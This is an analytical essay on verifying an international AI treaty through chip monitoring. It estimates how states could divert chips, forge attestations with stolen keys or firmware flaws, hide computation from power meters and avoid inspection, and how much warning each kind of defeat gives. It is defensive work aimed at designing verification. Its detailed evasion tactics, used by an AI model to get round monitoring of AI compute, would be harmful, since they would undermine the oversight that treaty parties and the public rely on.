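Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to apply with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if deliberate ÷ chance of the evidence if accidental).

The numbers here are illustrative assumptions, since nobody has data on treaty breakouts involving AI chips. Suppose accidents silence at least 100,000 of a state's chips about once a year, and other governments put the chance of a deliberate shutdown on that scale at 2% a year. If that many chips go silent and nothing else is known, the odds that the silence is deliberate are 0.02 to 1, a probability of about 2%.

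Now suppose that the silent chips are spread over several unconnected sites in one country, and that 90% of deliberate shutdowns but only 5% of accidents would look like this. The evidence multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 5 = 18, which brings them to 0.36 to 1, or a probability of 26%. That is high enough to justify demanding an urgent explanation, but an accident is still almost three times as likely as a breakout.

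The state's next actions can settle whether the silence was deliberate or came from breakdowns and lost chips. The table gives an assumed probability for each response under each explanation, with an assumed deadline of three days. Another assumption is that, for a given cause, the response does not depend on how many sites fell silent.

| Response within three days | Chance if deliberate | Chance if accidental | Resulting probability that the silence is deliberate |
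|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the silence and admits inspectors | 5% | 80% | 2% |
| Explains the silence but delays inspectors | 15% | 15% | 26% |
| Refuses to do either | 80% | 5% | 85% |

A government's explanation is weak evidence on its own, because one planning a breakout could also blame a burnt-out transformer. Giving inspectors access is more convincing because they can check the explanation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count the chips in declared data centres and set up cameras to ensure that none leave. After a mass silence, inspectors could repeat the count, look for broken seals, see whether the chips were running and watch the heartbeats resume. If the chips were present, intact and switched off, the probability of a breakout would fall well below the 2% in the table. An empty hall would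 be strong evidence of a breakout.

Three days should usually be enough time for a state to give an honest first answer. Meta has a tool that searches for the cause of a stalled training job in under five seconds. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. But some faults took Meta several days to trace. A state that still had no full diagnosis after three days might be telling the truth, but the missing diagnosis would not be a reason to keep inspectors out.

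The result depends heavily on the starting assumption. If other governments had put the chance of a deliberate shutdown at 0.2% a year instead of 2%, a refusal would raise the probability only to 37%. If they had put it at 20%, perhaps during a crisis, the same refusal would raise the probability to 98%. Two governments could therefore see the same evidence and disagree about whether a breakout had begun.

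A state may refuse inspectors even after a real accident because the silent site handles military secrets. If 30% of accidents at such sites led to a refusal, rather than 5%, the probability that the silence was deliberate would be 49% after a refusal instead of 85%. The parties could reduce this ambiguity by agreeing beforehand how inspectors would enter a secret site and what they could see. A state with an innocent explanation would then have less reason to refuse.

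A silence confined to one site is harder to interpret. Under the original assumptions, 95% of accidents affect a single site but only 10% of deliberate shutdowns do, so the probability of a breakout would be 3% even after a refusal. But 100,000 chips at one site may be enough for a forbidden training run, and a state that expects the other states to reason this way has a motive to limit its shutdown to one site. If half of all deliberate shutdowns were limited in this way, the probability after a refusal would be 14%. The threshold for inspecting large single sites should therefore be low, even though most of their outages will be accidents.

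### Chips that go missing a few at a time

A patient state might avoid the alarm by reporting a few more chips as broken or lost each month than really were, and moving the extra chips to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". It falls between overt and covert defeat, because the other parties see that the chips have stopped reporting but the state gives them a false reason. A state could also keep chips on older, laxer rules by claiming that they had been lost in transit and so could not prove which firmware they were running.

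Aarne and Petrie point out that this excuse is plausible only if there is "some non-trivial background rate" of real losses. Suppose that 2,000 of the state's million chips leave service for good each month, or 2.4% a year, and that the state secretly diverts another 50 each month. The monthly count has a standard deviation of √2,000 ≈ 45, so an extra 50 would not stand out. A running total reveals the diversion, because a steady excess grows in proportion to time while random variation grows only with the square root of time.

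| Months | Expected total | Standard deviation | Diverted chips | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 45 | 50 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 12,000 | 110 | 300 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 24,000 | 155 | 600 | 3.9 |
| 24 | 48,000 | 219 | 1,200 | 5.5 |

With the same alarm level of five standard deviations, the other parties would notice after 20 months, by which time the state would have diverted 1,000 chips. A slower diversion would take longer to detect and yield more chips in total. At 20 a month, the state could collect 2,500, but that would take more than ten years, and most of the chips would be obsolete by then.

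This calculation assumes that everyone knows the true rate of loss. That is the weak point of cumulative counts, because adding more months averages out chance but doesn't correct a mistaken baseline. If the parties expect 2,200 losses a month when the true figure is 2,000, the state can divert 200 chips a month indefinitely and its total will still match the expected losses. After a year it would have 2,400 chips, which at the H100 speed assumed earlier could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days.

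The baseline failure rate could easily be wrong by 10%. In the *DumpsterCluster* pod, about 6% of devices failed permanently in a year counting network cards and CPUs, but fewer than 1% counting only AI chips. A state could also exaggerate its failures from the first day of the agreement, so that the baseline already included the chips it meant to divert. Comparing failure rates for chips of the same model and age in different countries would help expose this, unless several parties were exaggerating.

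Verifying the destruction of failed chips removes much of the need to estimate how many have failed. Aarne and Petrie propose that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility, which would destroy them. A chip would then count as broken only once the facility had received it, and every other missing chip would count as lost. Chips in guarded data centres often break but should seldom disappear. If ten a month were normally lost, an extra 50 would put that month's total almost 16 standard deviations above normal.

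The facility would have to check that it was destroying the right object. A dead chip cannot sign an attestation, so staff would need to identify it by its markings or by physical examination, and a state might hand over a counterfeit. Many of IBM's hardware failures needed repair by the vendor, so chips regularly leave data centres for legitimate reasons. The registry would also have to track each of these chips to the workshop and back. Petrie and Aarne warn that maintenance could disguise tampering, and suggest controlling technicians' access or reducing the need for repairs.

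Some chips would still be lost, and Aarne and Petrie suggest denying them operating licences in a way that others can verify. This requires a separate licence for each chip, because an issuer cannot withhold a general licence from one device. A missing chip would then stop working when its current licence ran out. An honest state would lose nothing, since it no longer has the chip, but a state that had diverted chips would have to defeat the licence check on each one to keep using them.

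Denying licences works under a verification-only agreement only if the parties add a licensing mechanism to the chips. Without one, they have to rely on keeping the number of unexplained losses very small. Under a rule-enforcing agreement, the diverted chips would still be restricted, so the state would gain only a stock of chips whose mechanisms it could try to defeat in secret.

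## How would a covert defeat come to light, and how soon?

When a state passes off working chips as broken, others can count the missing chips. After a complete covert defeat, there are none to count, because every chip still sends its heartbeats on time and attests to approved firmware, even though some are doing forbidden work. The reporting schedule limits how long it takes to detect an overt defeat, but not a covert one. How soon a covert defeat comes to light depends on what inspectors happen to find, what instruments outside the chips measure and whether anyone talks.

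### How a compromised chip can keep reporting normally

A state could steal a chip's signing key, exploit a flaw in its firmware, compromise the production line, or physically tamper with finished chips. These methods differ mainly in how many chips they affect at once.

With a stolen key, the state can produce valid attestations whatever the chip is doing. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's chips, explains that each chip computes its attestation key from a secret fused into the hardware and measurements of its firmware. Anyone with that secret could sign as if the chip were running approved firmware. Scher and Thiergart point out that a stolen key would also let a state fake the chip's location. Since every chip has its own secret, stealing one compromises only that chip, but a leak at the factory could compromise many.

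A state that finds a firmware flaw can use it on every chip in its fleet that runs the affected version. Ansari considers sabotage of the production line the more serious threat from states, because a hidden weakness added during design, fabrication or packaging reaches a whole production run. Ansari thinks tampering with thousands of finished chips one by one would be economically implausible, even for very capable states. Ansari therefore argues that protection need not be perfect, as long as an attack leaves evidence that can be found later.

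### How far to trust a chip that the adversary holds

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) summarises two practical attacks, published in 2025, on trusted execution environments, the protected areas in server processors meant to keep data safe even from the machine's operator. Both attacks require physical access to the machine, and on some types of processor they let the attacker obtain the signing key and forge attestations. A real fix would require new hardware, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for one.

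As a stopgap, Sakurai proposes that the organisation guarding a machine certify that the processor is on its premises. This could reassure a bank that rents servers from a cloud company it trusts, but it would help little under a treaty, because that organisation would belong to the state under suspicion. Other parties would need their own people or equipment at the site.

The attacks that Sakurai describes target central processors, but they can also undermine attestation from AI chips. In one of them, researchers used stolen keys to run work on AI chips outside the protected areas while still passing NVIDIA's attestation checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the security problems of the features built into AI chips as severe and unsolved. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses these on-chip features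 and offers the most direct view of a computation. Two use separate devices that monitor network traffic and physical signals such as power, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues expect on-chip mechanisms to have irreparable flaws unless governments and companies make a major effort, although they allow that existing mechanisms might prove secure enough. Part of their evidence is the record of existing products. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies several times, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's relevant technologies. Some products have improved, and publicly known methods no longer work on up-to-date iPhones. But manufacturers are under commercial pressure to produce fast AI chips and release them quickly, and they usually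 cannot repair a hardware flaw after production. Replacing four million NVIDIA H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

This evidence comes from commercial products, and a mechanism built for a treaty might do better. Until someone has built and tested one, normal heartbeats from a data centre that only its owner can enter are weak evidence that the mechanisms there have not been defeated. Where monitoring cannot give enough assurance, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would require the chips to be off, with inspectors or other approved means continually checking that they stay off.

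### The chance that inspectors pick a compromised chip

Aarne and Petrie do not expect the first tamper-resistant enclosures to be perfect, so they want inspectors to choose chips at random from the registry and examine them for tampering. Suppose that inspectors select each chip with probability *p*. They miss any particular compromised chip with probability 1 − *p*, and if the selections are independent, they miss all *n* compromised chips with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that they select at least one is therefore

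1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Aarne and Petrie apply this formula to the factory, where they would test one in every 1,000 finished devices. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of selecting at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. (In their footnote, they mistakenly call this the probability of selecting none.) At this stage, testers can take detailed images of a device and check that it disables itself when someone tampers with it. The 63% does not cover tampering after delivery, which inspectors have to look for in chips that a data centre is using.

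When inspections are repeated, the formula can also be used to estimate detection time. After *k* rounds, the chance of having selected at least one compromised chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵏ. The table assumes a fleet of a million chips, of which inspectors examine one in 1,000, chosen at random, each month.

| Compromised chips | Chance of selecting one in a single round | Rounds for at least a 50% chance | Rounds for at least a 90% chance |
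|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 70 | 231 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 7 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 3 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1 | 1 |

Inspectors would probably find 1,000 compromised chips within three months, but 100 could go undetected for two years. Ten chips, which are too few for a large training run but enough to steal a model, would probably go undetected beyond their useful life.

A state could also start and finish a run between two monthly rounds, because at the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. Examining about 33 chips every day instead would close this gap without any more work. The chance of catching the state during the run would then be about 62%, however many chips it used, because using ten times as many would make them ten times easier to find but shorten the run to a tenth of the time. Detection would be almost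 certain for a run that used a hundred times as much computation.

### Whether inspectors recognise tampering

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every compromised chip they examine. If they recognise only a fraction *r*, the chance of success falls to

1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ.

With *r* at one in ten, 1,000 compromised chips are as hard to find as 100 would be for perfect inspectors, and reaching a 90% chance of finding one takes two years instead of three months. Even this estimate may be too optimistic, because it treats each mistake as independent. If a state has disguised all its compromised chips in the same way and the disguise fools the inspectors once, it will probably fool them every time, in which case more rounds of inspection would not help.

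A US smuggling case shows how this can happen. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over the diversion of AI servers to China. The men allegedly placed thousands of physical replicas in a warehouse in Southeast Asia after shipping the real servers onwards (Fortune, 2026). According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment describes two people preparing replicas with the expected labels and serial numbers before a Commerce Department check in December 2025. Checking a larger sample would not have helped an inspector who could not tell a replica from a real server.

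One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) puts the scheme's value at $2.5 billion and reports that Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges.

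Based on this case, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that inspectors confirm that the equipment works, examine the labels for signs of tampering and check the identity of everyone who meets them, since one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Requesting an attestation from a chip on the spot would be a stronger test than reading its serial number. This should expose a replica, but not a genuine chip that still produces a valid attestation after a state has compromised it.

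They also suggest that inspectors demand the return of randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. They propose this to check that exported chips are still in the right country, but under a treaty the same procedure could bring chips to a laboratory with better equipment than inspectors can carry. Returning the chips should disrupt data centres very little, since operators of one group of 1,056 NVIDIA chips already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. The laboratory staff would still have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers, and the operators of a military site might refuse to hand over chips.

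### Power-off logs and cameras

Logs and cameras can expose tampering even if it leaves no visible trace on the chip. An unexplained gap of several hours in a chip's power log would give inspectors a reason to examine that chip first. But a state can pass off the gap as a repair, and a log is no more trustworthy than the chip that keeps it. The other parties can compare the log with the heartbeats they have already received, which the state cannot edit. This check fails if the state has stolen the key and sent false heartbeats during the gap.

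Tamper-resistant cameras would show people opening servers or carrying chips away, but not software attacks or tampering that took place before the chips arrived. Someone would also have to look at the footage. In the Super Micro case, Fortune reported that surveillance cameras had allegedly filmed the preparation of the replicas, yet the replicas were still used later in the effort to deceive the Commerce Department.

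A state might also falsify the pictures. Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI can now generate a convincing live video of a compliant data centre. They recommend cameras that cryptographically identify themselves, each placed in view of another camera. With laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors already combine with cameras, the state would also have to deceive a second and quite different system.

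### Measuring power and network traffic from outside

Devices outside the chip can catch a false report because they don't rely on the chip's own reporting. A network tap could record a random sample of the data passing between chips and check whether it fits the declared work. Training on many chips requires a lot of communication, so a large forbidden run should produce traffic that doesn't fit. A tap that monitored only the links between servers would miss anything that happened within a single server. It would also be of little use if the traffic was encrypted and the verifier had no key. Baker and colleagues note that tapping all communication between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the surrounding hardware.

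Power meters are simpler and easier to add to existing data centres. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how much work an operator could hide from one. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy used limits the number of operations. But the energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules on NVIDIA A100 chips, depending mostly on the number format. The operator chooses the format, so the same meter reading can correspond to very different amounts of computation.

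The study defines β as the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter cannot rule out, divided by the most computation of the declared kind that the machine could have done in the same period. It assumes that the verifier trusts the meter and has confirmed that the declared work took place in the declared format. The hidden work has to fit within the energy that the verifier cannot account for, and within the time that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work takes up a fraction *h* of the machine's capacity, the measurements give approximately

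β(*h*) = the smaller of 2.14*h* + 0.26 and 2(1 − *h*).

The first expression is the energy limit, which rises with *h* because more declared work provides more cover. The second is the time limit, and its factor of 2 allows for the hidden work running in a format that is twice as fast. The two are equal at *h* = 0.42, where β reaches its maximum of 1.16. In the worst case, the meter cannot rule out that the machine did more hidden work than the total it could have done openly.

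That bound may be too pessimistic, because it combines several conditions that perhaps no real run could meet at once. But the researchers hid 0.41 of the machine's capacity in runs that used the same total energy as an honest run. The real limit in these conditions is between 0.41 and 1.16.

The bound would fall to 0.34 if the verifier could repeat the declared work on its own hardware and knew the speed and voltage at which the monitored chip ran. No method of observing speed and voltage is ready for use, and without one the bound stays near 1. The lowest figure, 0.059, also assumes that the hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads in the experiments and that the chip never idles in its lowest-power state.

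Even a hidden share of 0.059 may be too much for a low treaty ceiling. If that figure held for 100,000 H100s at peak speed, the hidden computation could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. The study doesn't show that it would hold, because Kimpson and colleagues tested only one older chip model, took readings from the chip's own energy counter rather than an external meter, and did not calculate a bound for a whole data centre. They also used only total energy. The pattern of power use over time, or a second signal such as electromagnetic emissions, might reveal more.

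Baker and colleagues conclude that outside measurements suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computation. Greater precision might require millions of sensors, one for every chip. Neither meters nor taps can detect anything at a site where nobody has installed them.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

People can reveal what instruments were not set up to measure, including undeclared sites and plans that a state has not yet carried out. Many people work on a leading AI model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A covert defeat would need more people to find weaknesses or modify chips. An engineer told Baker and colleagues that, by default, many people at a chip manufacturer would know about a change to an existing design.

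The formula for inspections also gives a rough estimate of how soon someone would reveal the violation. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 0.1% chance each year of revealing it to another party. If 300 people know, the chance that at least one reveals it within a year is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26%, and the cumulative chance passes 50% during the third year. If only ten people know, the chance is 1% a year. Nobody has measured the real rate, and it would depend heavily on the state. Baker and colleagues suggest raising it through anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between employees and verifiers. Interviews might also expose inconsistencies in a false account.

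A state can respond by involving only a few carefully vetted people and watching them closely. AI may make that easier. Baker and colleagues expect that automated engineering could reduce how many people need to know.

Intelligence agencies can look for a covert defeat without the suspected state's cooperation. Aarne and Petrie expect them to watch for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes, buildings with no clear purpose and companies that look like fronts, much as they have looked for secret nuclear sites. They may learn of a plan before anyone has tampered with a chip, or not until years after the forbidden training has finished. Intelligence is also hard for third parties to check, so a state without strong agencies may have to rely on another government's claims.

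### Thousands of altered chips, or one flaw

The detection time depends most on whether the state has to alter its chips physically. Suppose it modifies ten chips a day and returns them to its data centres, while inspectors examine one in 1,000 of the fleet each month, spread evenly over the days. The chance that inspectors have examined a modified chip passes 50% after about 65 days, when the state has modified only about 650. If the state modified 100 a day, the chance would pass 50% after about 20 days, when it had modified about 2,000. If it modified ten a day but inspectors recognised only one in ten of the modified chips they examined, the chance that they had recognised one would pass 50% after about 200 days, also at about 2,000 chips.

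Physical work leaves other traces. Technicians have to take chips out of service, which shows up in logs or on camera, and more technicians know about the operation. A state could reduce these risks by working on the chips before installing them, but each tampered chip would remain as evidence that an inspector might find later.

Exploiting a software flaw leaves far less evidence than physical tampering. A small team can look for a flaw on a few chips in a closed laboratory, and once it finds one, the state may be able to exploit it on 100,000 chips within hours or days. Inspectors will find no physical signs of this, however many chips they examine, because nobody has opened an enclosure. The manufacturer may discover the same flaw and fix it with an update, but this would not show that anyone had used it.

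The remaining chances of detection would come from network taps, power meters, intelligence work and the few people who knew. If all of these failed, the other parties might learn of the breakout only when the state used or announced the forbidden model, with no warning time.

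## How much warning does each kind of defeat give?

Whether a state defeats its chip mechanisms overtly or covertly, it has to do two things to reach the forbidden capability. It has to make enough chips usable without their mechanisms, which takes a time *E*, and then train a model on them, which takes a time *R*. Breakout time is the sum of the two. After an overt defeat, detection time is the delay *L* until the other parties have confirmed the alarm, so

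warning time after an overt defeat = *E* + *R* − *L*, or zero if *L* is longer than *E* + *R*.

A covert defeat replaces *L* with a detection time *D* that nobody can know in advance:

warning time after a covert defeat = *E* + *R* − *D*, or zero if *D* is longer than *E* + *R*.

*R* is usually longer in the covert case, because a state that is hiding can use fewer chips.

### An overt defeat, with and without secret preparation

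Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 90 days and the other parties need three days to confirm the alarm. Under a verification-only agreement, *E* is zero because the chips never blocked forbidden work, so the warning time is 0 + 90 − 3 = 87 days. Under a rule-enforcing agreement, the state might need 180 days to free its chips, which would give the other parties 180 + 90 − 3 = 267 days of warning.

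Under the rule-enforcing agreement, 177 of those days pass before training can start. Under the verification-only agreement, training may already have been running for three days when the other parties confirm the alarm. A day of warning before training starts is worth more than a day during it, because a state that has to stop partway through a run still has a partly trained model, which it could move elsewhere and continue training.

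Each day that the other states remain in doubt shortens their warning by a day. If the state blamed a power failure convincingly enough to stretch *L* to 30 days, the two warning times would fall to 60 and 240 days. If tamper response destroyed half of the chips, the rest would need about 180 days instead of 90 for the same run, which would give the other states 90 more days of warning.

The 267-day figure assumes that the state starts looking for a way around the mechanisms only on the day it stops hiding. Suppose that 150 of the 180 days go into developing a method and 30 into applying it to the whole fleet. If the state developed the method secretly beforehand, *E* would be only 30 days when its chips fell silent, and 117 days of warning would remain. Counting from the first secret step gives the same result, because breakout would still take 270 days and detection would come on day 153.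 The other parties would have to plan for 117 days of warning, because they couldn't tell from the silence whether the state already had a method.

If secret preparation has a 5% chance of being discovered each month, the other parties would have a 23% chance of finding out during the five months. Discovery would give them between four and eight months of warning. But the chance of discovery may be much lower for a small team working on a few chips in a closed laboratory.

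The kind of attack determines how much of *E* a state can complete in secret. A state can look for a software flaw in advance, then exploit it across the whole fleet within days. To open thousands of monitored chips in advance without being detected, it would also have to fake their reports.

Physical work has a drawback for the other parties, though, because the state can start training on the first chips while its technicians free the rest. If the technicians work at a steady rate, the average chip will have trained for half of the time it takes to free them all, so the run can end that much sooner than if it had started after the last chip was freed. This requires adding chips to a run in progress, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, believes is possible with engineering effort. The table shows how this changes the warning time, in days, for three ways of spending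 the 180 days.

| How the state spends the 180 days | No secret preparation | Method developed in secret | Method developed in secret, and chips join the run as they become free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 days finding a flaw, 1 day applying it | 267 | 88 | 88 |
| 150 days developing a method, 30 days applying it | 267 | 117 | 102 |
| 180 days of physical work on the chips | 267 | 267 | 177 |

In the worst case considered here, mechanisms that a state can defeat only by working on every chip still give 177 days of warning. Mechanisms that can be defeated through a single flaw give 88 days, one more than the verification-only agreement. For early warning, the time a state needs to apply an attack to all its chips therefore matters more than the time it needs to develop the attack.

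Under a verification-only agreement, a state can do part of the training in secret. If it trained covertly on a tenth of its chips for a year, it would complete about 36 days' worth of a run that takes the whole fleet 90 days. If it then stopped all its chips from reporting and used them to finish, the rest would take about 54 days, and the warning would be about 51 days instead of 87. With a 5% risk of discovery each month, the state would have a 54% chance of getting through that year undiscovered.

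### A covert defeat on a tenth of the chips

If the state stayed hidden throughout and used only a tenth of its chips, the run would take ten times as long, or about 30 months. Assume that it can free the chips almost immediately, and that each month brings a 5% chance of discovery. (That is about twice the risk from the 300 insiders in the earlier whistleblower example.) The chance that it finishes unnoticed is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. The average warning time is

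30 − (1 − 0.95³⁰) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 14 months.

The amount subtracted, just under 16 months, is the average time until the others discover the run or the state completes it, whichever happens first.

The covert defeat's average warning of fourteen months is five times the 87 days that an overt defeat gives under a verification-only agreement, and far more than 267 days. The covert defeat can still be worse for the other parties, because that average combines some very long warnings with about a one-in-five chance of none. In this example, the covert defeat gives less than 87 days of warning 25% of the time, and less than 267 days 34% of the time. If governments needed two months to respond, they would have enough time after every one of these overt defeats but too little after 24% of the covert ones, and an extra year of warning in the other cases would not make up for that.

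The other parties would also know less when they discovered a covert defeat. After an overt defeat, they know to within a few days when the chips stopped reporting. If they find a secretly compromised chip, they still have to work out when the forbidden training began, which could be last week or two years ago. Until they find it, they will have kept to the agreement themselves. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model of a race between two powers, the first to defect has close to an even chance of winning if the other notices quickly, but a much better chance if it builds a large lead first.

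The results depend heavily on the monthly risk of discovery, which nobody has measured.

| Chance of discovery each month | Chance of no warning | Average warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 4 months |
| 2% | 55% | 7 months |
| 5% | 21% | 14 months |
| 10% | 4% | 20 months |

If the chance of detection were 0.7% a month, the average warning would be about 87 days, the same as for the overt defeat under a verification-only agreement, but the state would escape detection 81% of the time.

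The table also assumes that the chance of detection each month is independent of earlier months, but a disguise that fools inspectors once may fool them every time. Suppose the other parties think the monthly chance of detection is equally likely to be 10% or zero. The average is still 5%, but the chance of no warning is 52% and the average warning is ten months.

Some instruments do become more reliable the longer a run lasts. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) analyses how a verifier could use a site's power meter to notice training that the operator tries to conceal. A detector flags each five-minute window of readings that looks like training. It flags about 1% of windows at a site without training, and several times as many even for the concealed runs that are hardest to detect in the analysis. The difference adds up over time, so the verifier eventually notices. A slow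 run on a tenth of the chips would give the verifier more time, if the site has a meter the verifier can trust.

An undeclared site would have no such meter. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably find unconcealed data centres above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. If a state actively conceals its sites, they cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest would be hard to hide. They also cite estimates that outsiders can trace the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

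The covert run may also take less than 30 months. Large clusters lose more time to communication and breakdowns than small ones, so a tenth of the chips can do more than a tenth of the work. If doubling the number of chips made training only 1.8 times as fast, a tenth of the chips would take seven times as long as the whole fleet, or about 21 months. The average warning would fall to eight months, and the chance of no warning would rise to 34%.

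### How long frontier training runs take

Ninety days is a reasonable figure for the largest runs with published estimates, but those estimates are getting old. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 open-weight and open-source model releases. Only two gave enough detail on how long development took, and only two did so for the computation used in the final training run. Companies that keep their models closed often say even less. These examples come from Epoch AI's data on notable models:

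| Model | Published | Computation (FLOP) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 days |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 days |

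Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 but took slightly less time to train, because xAI had far more computing power. EXAONE took longer than either, although it used less than a hundredth of Grok 3's computation. Its average training speed was equivalent to about 600 H100s running at 40% of their peak. *R* therefore depends as much on how many chips a state has as on how large a model it wants.

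Epoch AI found that training times for 38 leading language models released since 2020 grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If that trend continued from Grok 3, a training run would take about 165 days at the end of 2026, and the verification-only agreement would give 162 days of warning. But the four largest models in the table all took between 89 and 100 days to train, so the growth may have stopped around 2023.

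Newer models have not always needed larger runs either. As of July 2026, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP per training run, many of them far less. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) and noted that these models included some that had advanced the frontier.

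The next table shows how long runs of different sizes would take if speed rose in proportion to the number of chips. The first two rows use the earlier assumption that an H100 achieves 40% of its peak. The Grok 4 row uses Epoch AI's estimate that the run took 246 million H100-hours.

| Run | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's ceiling | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
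| 10²⁶ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| Grok 4 | 2.8 years | 103 days | 10 days |

With 100,000 H100s, a state could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, and a verification-only agreement would give 26 days of warning. With a million, the run would end just as the other parties confirmed the alarm. A million chips would probably take longer than the table shows, because large clusters lose efficiency. But individual sites are growing quickly. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated that, as of December 2025, the largest data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs in parallel each month. A single run of that scale would take about a day and a half if it could use all the site's chips without losing efficiency. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete more than 225 such runs a month by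 the end of 2027.

Companies run many experiments at various scales before the final run, however. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* draws on figures that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public in January 2026. If the final run takes less than half of the total compute, and a state had to run all the experiments on the same chips after its breakout, *R* would more than double, from 90 days to over 180.

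A state could avoid some of that delay by doing its experiments earlier, within the agreement's limits, or by copying what others have published. Developers that are catching up should in theory need fewer experiments. MiniMax's spending fits this but Z.ai's does not, and Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive. A state that wanted a model well beyond today's would have less to copy and would need more chips. An Epoch AI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* put the minimum for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at 200,000 chips.

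### Shorter routes to the forbidden capability

Better algorithms reduce the computation that a given capability requires. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP. The run took around half the computation of GPT-3, which would put it below the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. The comparison covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that makes it useful for complex tasks. But if a state could cut the whole of *R* by the same factor, 90 days would shrink to less than two, and the other parties need three days to confirm the alarm. A verification-only agreement would then give no warning.

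Progress in pretraining has also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Both larger training runs and better algorithms lower it, so the figure doesn't show how much less computation a given capability now needs. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at their proposed ceiling more capable over time.

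If algorithms kept improving, a covert run of 30 months would be a poor plan. A state could finish earlier by waiting, since each month of delay would reduce the work still to do. Suppose that progress divides the necessary computation by *g* each year. Waiting then saves time for as long as the run would otherwise last more than

1 ÷ ln *g* years.

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives *g* ≈ 4, so the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months. A state that secretly used chips it already had would benefit only from better algorithms, so its limit would be 1 ÷ ln 3 years, or about 11 months. In the earlier example, the state would wait 11 months, train for 11 and finish after 22 months instead of 30.

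The shorter run would be much harder to catch because the chips would do nothing forbidden for the first 11 months. If the 5% risk applied only while the chips were training, the chance of no warning would rise from 21% to 57%, and the average warning would fall from 14 months to just over two. A research ban that slowed the improvement of algorithms would therefore also lengthen the warning of a covert run.

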